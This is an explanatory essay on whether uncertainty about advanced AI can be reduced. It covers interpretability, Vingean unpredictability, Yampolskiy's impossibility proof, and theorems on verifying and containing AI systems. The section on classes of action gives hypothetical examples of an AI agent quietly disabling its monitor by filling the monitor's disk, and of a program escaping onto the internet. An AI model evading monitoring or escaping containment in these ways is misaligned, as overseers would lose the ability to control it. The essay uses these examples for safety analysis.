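# Is uncertainty about advanced AI permanent or temporary?

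## What is uncertain about advanced AI, and what would make it permanent

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty about advanced AI is temporary or permanent. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) cannot fully explain how those models work, list in advance everything they will do, or predict well what models will be capable of in two years. Some researchers expect ordinary science to resolve most of this, as it did for earlier technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Others think part of the uncertainty is permanent, however much is spent on research. The answer matters to governments and companies because the main reason to postpone a decision that is hard to reverse is that people will know more later.

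### Grown rather than built

A frontier model is a neural network: a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. Training consists of giving the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, nudging every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong, and then repeating this an enormous number of times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write a simple version of the rule in one line:

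θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the network's error on the data, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the step size.

Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up using. A video game character says a line of dialogue because a programmer put it there. In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with generative AI. He borrows co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as grown more than built. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the position of each leaf. Similarly, a developer chooses the layout of the calculation, the data and the learning rule, and gets back a file of numbers.

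Researchers can record every weight and intermediate result in a neural network, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than opacity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a researcher may find one number that responds to faces and still know nothing about the network as a whole.

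### Mechanism, behaviour and development

"We don't understand AI" can mean that nobody knows how a system works inside, what it will do, or when and how AI will develop. People often mix up these questions of mechanism, behaviour and development, but answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Understanding how an AI system works and predicting what it will do are less closely tied than Amodei suggests. He argues that developers who cannot read a model's internal workings cannot rule out that it will deceive them. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its engineers had designed the machine themselves and still could not say which move it would make next, though they could say with some confidence that it would try to win. Developers can also predict some aspects of a system's behaviour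 without understanding its mechanism. They use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computation, to predict how well a large network will perform while knowing very little about what goes on inside it.

An AI system's behaviour also gets harder to check as the range of things it can do widens. A tester of a flight-booking tool can list the mistakes that matter, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and check for each one. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics.

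AI development depends as much on people as on machines. Budgets, secrecy, and which ideas people happen to try all affect it. Even with a complete theory of today's networks, we would not know what a rival laboratory discovered last month. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, is more confident about what AI will make possible in the long run than about next year's developments, so whether uncertainty about AI development is permanent may depend on how far ahead we look.

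### Reducible and structural uncertainty

If a coin may be biased, the share of heads in n tosses gives an estimate of p, its true chance of heads. The standard error of that estimate (roughly, how far off it is likely to be) is √(p(1−p)/n). For a coin close to fair, this is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and about 0.005 after 10,000. The error shrinks more slowly as tosses accumulate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts the error tenfold, while the next 1,000 cut it by a factor of only 1.41. Even 10,000 tosses don't make the next toss of a fair coin any easier to predict. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a gambler who knows this can expect to guess right nine times in ten at best.

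Statisticians call uncertainty about the coin's bias epistemic and uncertainty about the toss aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both, but could settle the second with a dictionary. The distinction matters only if the guesser can delay the decision or find out more.

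The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the observer's model and tools. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin in flight could predict the landing better than chance. Some of the uncertainty that had seemed random would then be a matter of knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, describes two schools that disagree over a similar case. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error. One school counts that error as irreducible, given the choice of a straight line, while the other says the analyst should have chosen a curve.

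In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the ways of gathering data open to the observer. Suppose a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1 with equal chance. In place A, an observer sees fair coin flips, whatever the switch's position. In place B, the observer sees the position itself. Someone who has only gathered data in A must now guess what B will show. The uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, since one look at B would reveal the answer, yet no amount of further data from A reduces it. If a small share of the observations comes from B, the uncertainty does fall, but the number of observations required grows in inverse proportion to that share. With one observation in a million from B, the observer needs roughly a million observations before learning much.

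AI testing poses a similar problem. Developers watch a model in tests and in everyday use, and want to know how it would act with more power or opportunity than either provides. Real models are probably easier to predict than Young's switch, since behaviour in one setting usually carries some information about behaviour in another, but it is hard to say in advance how much.

Reducible uncertainty is uncertainty that more evidence, better theory or more computation would shrink. Structural uncertainty is whatever remains however much people learn, because of logic, computation, missing information or the kind of question they are asking. It includes more than the randomness of a coin toss. A neural network is a fixed calculation, apart from the randomness deliberately added to how chatbots choose words, so a claim that its behaviour is permanently uncertain has to rest on something other than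 randomness. Whoever makes the claim should also be able to say, as Young points out, why no other source of evidence would help.

### Knightian uncertainty

Everyone agrees on the possible outcomes of tossing the coin, which is not true of many questions about AI. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. "Knightian uncertainty" now means a situation in which nobody can defend any particular probability.

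Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, explains in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* why this might apply to AI. Someone two centuries ago who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every existing science and every future one they could imagine, and still missed computer science. Other questions are malformed, like asking how heavy phlogiston is (the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off). Some of today's questions about AI may be malformed too. One commenter on Ngo's essay was unsure whether AI "bootstrapping", meaning AI that improves itself, would turn out to be a meaningful concept. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether an analyst's variables and categories are the right ones as a third kind of uncertainty, which it calls ontological. The usual statistical remedies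 do not resolve it. Averaging over many models, for instance, covers only the models that somebody thought to include.

Several of Ngo's readers disputed that Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. One preferred to call it model error. Another argued that a good model has parts that can fail visibly, so its owner will notice when events depart from it and can name in advance the main ways this might happen. Ngo partly agreed, conceding that the label "Knightian" suggests something irreducible when people do have ways of reducing it, and the essay itself proposes giving a percentage to "this is the wrong question". That concession seems right, and it counts against treating Knightian uncertainty as permanent by definition. New concepts do arrive, as computer science did, but nobody can predict when. That may be almost as bad as permanent uncertainty for a planner who has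 to choose a date for a decision.

### Unknowable in principle, in practice, in time

People who call something about AI unknowable may be making any of three claims of very different strength.

Something is unknowable in principle if no method could settle it. The standard example is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It shows that no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem does not rule out proving things about one particular program.

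Something is unknowable in practice if no feasible method could settle it. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. If an AI agent managing a company were like that, the owners could learn what it would do over a year only by letting it run the company, or an equally detailed simulation, for a year. This is logically possible, but it would take a lot of resources, and the knowledge may come too late to prevent any damage. However, Yampolskiy also reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible systems become predictable if the observer ignores small details.

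The weakest claim is that something is unknowable in time, meaning that no method will settle it before somebody has to decide. In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings, would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He wrote in the same essay that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the understanding is possible but comes three to nine years late. (Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was to reliably detect most problems in a model.) For many decisions, this weakest claim is enough to support the argument for caution without the theorems.

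### Three positions

The most optimistic view is that AI is in the phase that comes before a mature science. Simon and colleagues compare neural networks to steam engines, which worked before thermodynamics explained them, and to aeroplanes, which helped bring about the theory of aerodynamics. One objection is that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that theorists now have many new regularities to measure, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The theory they foresee, which they call learning mechanics, would describe averages and broad statistics of training, so it would be better at explaining how AI systems work than at predicting whether a given system will mislead a given user. Their view can be tested against a list of ten open problems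 that they expect to be solved within a decade. One is to predict, before training, the exponents in scaling laws, which determine how fast error falls as models grow. Researchers currently have to measure these exponents. If they still have to in 2036, the analogy with steam engines will look much weaker.

Yampolskiy holds that the uncertainty is structural. In *Unpredictability of AI* he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its goals, and offers a short proof that it holds for any system smarter than every human. This narrow definition still allows statistical predictions that beat chance. He quotes at length two critics who think some broader predictions are possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to follow economic logic in some respects,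 and the physicist Michael Nielsen expects the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but not that they can make it entirely safe. By the September 2026 interview he was comparing the search for a controllable superintelligence to the search for a perpetual motion machine, because such a system would have to never make a mistake. Today's failures of prediction are weak evidence for his view, because people who think the uncertainty is temporary expect them too. A long run of correct predictions about the specific actions of more capable systems in unfamiliar situations would be real evidence against it.

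Drexler, writing only about competition between states, argues that uncertainty about near-term AI is built into how the technology is developed. He says no amount of intelligence or investment can remove it, partly because research runs along many lines at once and partly because rivals hide what they have. His example of hiding is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years until it was discovered in 2023. It would support his claim if forecasts of the next year's capabilities stayed poor even as forecasters' data and methods improved. The uncertainty that comes from secrecy looks less permanent, though, and Drexler's own proposal that rivals verify one another's systems assumes that they could reduce some of it.

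Researchers may also be able to understand each system given time, but have to start almost from the beginning with the next. Amodei comes closest to this view when he describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He reported that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concept-like patterns in one medium-sized model and thought that even a small model might contain a billion. Larger models are more complicated still. Drexler expects researchers to spend less effort on familiar designs and more on new ones as AI makes experiments cheaper, which is a reason to think the problem will keep recurring. How serious it is depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different designs and training data represent the world in similar ways, and increasingly so as they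 grow, though the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured. If that holds up, explaining one model will help researchers explain its successor. A direct test would set a standard, such as finding a fault that a colleague has planted in the model, and record how long researchers take to meet it after each new model's release. A delay that shrank from one generation to the next would favour Simon and colleagues' account, while a steady one would mean that each new model does set researchers back. If the delay grew, people would always be using systems that they did not yet understand, even if researchers eventually came to understand every one of them.

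## Predicting a system more capable than its observers

That kind of lag might end if AI progress slowed. An older argument holds that extra time would not help, because people cannot predict anything more intelligent than themselves. Its best-known source is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that after this event, which he called the Singularity, people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

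Vinge thought that science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set stories millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation soon led to the unknowable. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

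Even Vinge did not treat the future as wholly unknowable. In his 1993 essay, he admits that he has only analogies for what would follow the Singularity, chiefly the rise of humans among the other animals. He still makes predictions about that period, for instance that machines of roughly human ability would go on doing routine work inside larger systems. In a 2005 talk at the USENIX conference, he presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios, though the most likely of those that were not disasters.

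### Moves and outcomes

Observers might be able to predict the outcome a more capable system will reach even when they cannot predict its individual actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* with a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the move that looks best to a weak player, so the guess for a given position would be the same whoever was playing. The belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because it implies that he will probably win.

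Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Between equals the expected score is 0.5. A 400-point advantage gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Suppose an amateur plays a series of stronger and stronger opponents. Their moves get harder to guess, since more of them rest on ideas that the amateur has never met, while the result gets easier to guess.

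Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. (With 20 legal moves and no idea which is likelier, each would get 5%.) RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore gives both machines the same move probabilities on each turn, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

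Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but knows where the journey will end. The visitor can predict the destination because they know that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the roads.

Some environments are too chaotic for any planner to predict far ahead. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a simple rule in which each number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. Someone who measures the starting value to within a ten-billionth can forecast about 49 steps ahead. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends the forecast only to 74 steps. The paper cites research that puts a limit of 15 or 16 days on local weather forecasts, whoever or whatever makes them. People can therefore predict that a superintelligence (a system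 smarter than any person) will not know whether it will rain in a particular town two months from now. The paper also concludes that such machines may be only marginally better than humans at planning. That seems too strong, because many hard tasks, such as finding a mathematical proof, don't require forecasting a chaotic system.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the unpredictability of moves into a proof by contradiction:

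1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition was false.

Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point but qualifies it, stating that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

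The proof rules out only exact prediction, so it does not rule out an observer who is wrong about one decision in a thousand. But rare errors can matter a great deal. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. Someone who could predict 95% of an AI system's actions might still miss the ones that decide the result.

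Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which compares an observer's beliefs before and after seeing an action. The usual formula is

S = Σ P(h|a) log₂ [P(h|a) / P(h)]

The sum runs over the observer's hypotheses h, where P(h) is the probability of h before the action a and P(h|a) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a spectator thinks a hidden chess player is equally likely to be a master or a beginner, and one brilliant move raises the probability of "master" to 0.9. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The next output of a random number generator may be much harder to guess than a chess move, but if the spectator already knows that the source is random, the output changes no beliefs about it and the surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise can therefore distinguish ingenuity from noise, while a count of wrong guesses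 cannot.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. This is doubtful, because a beginner who knows the opponent is a grandmaster learns little from one more baffling move, however wide the gap. If surprise depends on what the observer already knows, then some of it can be reduced. Actions that nobody had thought of are harder to deal with. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that a related measure becomes infinite when an event occurs that the observer had assigned zero probability.

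### Copies, other AIs and checking

The developers of an AI system can use machines to predict what it will do. They hold the weights, so they can give a second copy of the system the same input and read its answer before the first copy acts. If they also remove the randomness from how it chooses words, the prediction can be close to exact, and they don't have to be as smart as the system to read it. One of Arbital's readers argued similarly that a person with enough time could carry out every step of Deep Blue's calculation with pencil and paper. A defender of the proof could reply that a person with a copy is, as a team, as smart as the system. That reply keeps the proof valid, but the theorem then no longer applies to developers, because they always have a copy.

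Running a copy of a system to predict its behavior is less useful in practice than it sounds. An agent that works for weeks gets input from customers, rivals and websites that react to what it does, and developers cannot give the copy that input in advance. They may also fail to understand the copy's output. A developer could have the full text of a 10,000-line program that the system was about to write and still not know what the program would do.

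Another AI could do the predicting, but if it is as capable as the system it watches, people have the same difficulty with the predictor. A weaker one might be easier to trust, and there is some evidence that weaker systems can learn to predict stronger ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess by playing against itself. They took an early version that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a chosen set of positions, and trained it on a small number of the finished version's choices. It then did as well on similar, unseen positions as it would have after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Learning to predict the stronger player meant learning to play more like it, which is consistent with Yampolskiy's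 second step. But his proof treats the gap between predictor and predicted as fixed, and in this study teaching narrowed it.

Often nobody needs to predict a system's action, because the system can propose it and wait for approval. Checking a proposal can be far easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a formula ever sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture said that if a formula never does this, it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

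In July 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the formula is locally invertible, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of its three parts is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At one of the points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), this equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required, and the rest of the check uses the same kind of algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a confirmation of the result with proof-checking software, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

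The formula was hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that roughly 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. The formula uses three polynomials in three variables, and a typical polynomial of their degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the formula.

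The check was easy because mathematicians agree on exactly what counts as a counterexample. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a case where checking would be harder. Someone from the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand why running river water over its surfaces would help. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no chance to switch it on, they could not tell that it would work. A superhuman system's plan for running a company may be hard to check in the same way, unlike the formula.

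### Classes of action and unknown goals

Safety often depends on a broad prediction, such as that an AI agent will not disable the software that monitors it. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out such predictions. It infers that anyone who can predict a system must match its intelligence, but this inference fails here, since knowing that Kasparov will not resign on the first move brings no one closer to playing like him. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a novice facing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but can be sure that it will not knock the board over.

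The novice is safe because the program has no arm. An agent with access to a company's computers has many more options. It could stop a monitor without appearing to switch it off, for instance by filling the disk where the monitor stores its records. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio, escapes onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A useful prediction therefore has to be about the result, in this case that the monitor keeps working, and has to hold whatever the agent does, including things nobody has thought of. Whether anyone can prove such a prediction about a particular program is a question for the theory of computation.

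Predicting success from skill also requires knowing what the agent is trying to do. Suppose a chess opponent rated 800 points higher may be trying to win or to lose, and can do either almost at will. If p is the probability that the opponent wants to win, its expected score is about 0.99p. An observer who is sure the opponent wants to win predicts 0.99. If the observer thinks the two goals are equally likely, the prediction falls to about 0.5, the same as for a game between equals, and knowing the opponent's skill no longer makes it more confident.

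Arbital argues that some predictions are possible even when a system's goal is unknown. Explorers who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. Agents with very different aims may likewise need many of the same resources. This helps predict an AI system's methods, but not whether people would like the results.

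Bostrom was more optimistic in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He reasoned that a superintelligence could make the world fit its values and that its creators could influence those values, so one could predict the future by working out what the creators will value. This assumes that they succeed in giving the system the values they intend. If they cannot tell whether they have succeeded, a more capable system makes the outcome more extreme but no easier to predict.

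### Whether human comprehension has a ceiling

Vinge distinguished minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are better in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If people stand to advanced AI as dogs stand to people, we cannot, even in principle, understand some of what it knows. One weakness of the analogy is that people, unlike dogs, can write things down, invent notation and carry out a calculation one step at a time. Yudkowsky's air conditioner is also evidence against a fixed limit on human understanding, because people in the 11th century lacked the physics to understand it, and people with much the same brains later learned that physics. But someone can follow every step of a calculation without seeing why it works, so the analogy alone cannot settle whether such a limit exists.

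Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn chess concepts they did not already have from AlphaZero, a superhuman program trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. AlphaZero evaluates many lines of play before it moves, and Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger along the line it chose than along the lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it and if it matched AlphaZero's games better than it matched those of human grandmasters. The first condition removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the remainder.

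They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, and tried to find the move that AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each round and improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5, while the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

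This is close to a direct test of whether people can learn to predict a system more capable than they are, and the hit rate nearly doubled. But the test was very small and had no comparison group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues had also selected concepts that another program could learn, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

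The lessons contained no verbal explanations, and for one concept the researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles had in common for AlphaZero. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero prepares to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which violates an elementary rule about the value of pieces, to gain a long-term advantage. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, which suggests that people can learn to use an idea nobody has managed to define.

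Mathematicians got further with the Jacobian counterexample. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, reports that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. The paper identifies simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. Tao presents a geometric explanation that builds the whole formula, up to trivial changes of variable, from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different points end up in the same place. As long as the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, small changes cannot confuse the three cases, so the formula passes the local test. The construction also requires a certain curved space to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional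 space. Tao proves this by calculation, but does not have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

Tao's explanation would be just as good if a person had found the formula, because it doesn't cover how Fable found it, which alternatives Fable tried, or what Fable would do if asked for something else. People could understand all of an AI system's output in this way and still be unable to predict what it would do next. The grandmasters' final round of puzzles was a better test of understanding the system, since they had to predict its choices in positions they had never seen. Even after the lesson, they were wrong slightly more often than right.

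## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Engineers verify the software that schedules some trains, which means they establish by proof or exhaustive check, and not by testing samples alone, that it has a particular property. Verifying an AI agent would support the kind of broad prediction that Yampolskiy's proof leaves possible, such as that the agent's monitor will keep working whatever the agent does. Several researchers argue that theorems about computation, some of them from the 1930s, rule out such verification for advanced AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed dozens of such theorems and concluded that those about logical deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security. How much uncertainty these theorems make permanent depends on which programs each one covers and what the verifier is allowed to examine.

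### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. If such a procedure, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. D would loop forever if H's answer was "finishes" and stop if it was "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either answer from H about D would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

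Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't cover the length of the code, which anyone can measure. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program answers "yes" to every question. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program T halts. We would write a new program that first runs T and then answers "yes" to whatever it was asked. The new program would answer "yes" to every question if T halts, and would never answer if T runs forever. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

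Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their program HaltHarm runs T, which is harmless in itself, and then carries out an action that harms people. It does harm if and only if T halts, so no procedure can decide for every program and input whether running it would harm anyone. They extend this result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

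### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system. Even Yampolskiy noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

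One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports the reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 nobody knew the busy beaver even for very simple machines with five internal states, because nobody had determined whether about 40 of them ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these cases and proved that the existing record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver. But the theorem also implies that any fixed method will fail on machines above some size, so researchers will always need new ideas for larger ones.

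Individual programs can be hard too. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if they find one. Proving whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has resisted proof for more than 250 years. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems give an even stronger example. A program could search through all the proofs in a consistent mathematical system that includes arithmetic, and do something dangerous if it finds a contradiction. The program is safe because the system contains no contradictions, but the system cannot prove that the program is safe. CSER responds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is true of ordinary software, but less obviously true of a neural network, which nobody writes line by line.

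CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. That is a claim about engineering, and computability theory does not support it. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but this tells us little about how predictable the person is. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a more recent paper, argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. This argument has the same weakness, since a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory and its owner can still be sure what the payroll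 software will do.

The theorems also allow for a checker whose only errors are false alarms, which matters a great deal for safety. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe will let no harmful program through, as long as its proofs are correct. It will block some harmless programs, and by Rice's theorem no improvement can remove all of these errors. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the practical consequence as an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

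### Building from parts that halt

Even if nobody can verify every program, developers could restrict themselves to those they can verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a few components proven to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an unlimited number of systems that have the property by construction.

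Their first requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network does, because it has finitely many layers and each performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input also has a fixed size of L bits, the question is decidable, because a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output. But for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, L is 784, which gives about 10²³⁶ inputs, too many for anyone to check.

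Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. This guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge on every input, without anyone having to understand the network. The guarantee can fail for an agent, which calls the network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Forcing the loop to stop after a set number of steps restores it.

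Melo and colleagues accept that a system that halts may still be misaligned, since halting only makes it possible to determine whether it is. They identify the judge as the main practical difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time might approve each of 200 ordinary bank transfers that together empty an account. A judge that could recognise every harmful plan would need a mathematical definition of harm, which nobody has. This obstacle is separate from undecidability, and a better theory of computation would not remove it.

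### The trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier of AI systems can have any two of three desirable properties but never all three, if alignment means correct behaviour on every possible input. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For example, a verifier that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but useless, because it also certifies every misaligned system.

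Agarwal has two arguments for this, one about evidence and one about computation. The first uses a system with a single parameter, θ. The system receives a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and outputs 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries nothing in that range cannot tell which one is aligned.

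More tests shrink the problem slowly. A set of n test inputs divides the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that gap. Systems with thresholds on either side of the boundary, but inside the gap, give identical answers to every test. A sound verifier has to refuse them all, including the aligned half, so it leaves uncertified a range of aligned thresholds at least this wide:

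1 / (2(n + 1))

With 9 tests this is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.0005.

The bound applies only to a tester who picks every input in advance without knowing where the boundary is. A tester who knows the boundary is 0.05 can test that one input. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. An output of 0 means θ is at least 0.05, so the tester wrongly refuses an aligned system only if its θ is exactly 0.05. Even without knowing the boundary, a tester who chooses each input after seeing the last result can halve the range of possible values of θ with every test. After 9 tests, this leaves an uncertified range of about 0.001 instead of 0.05.

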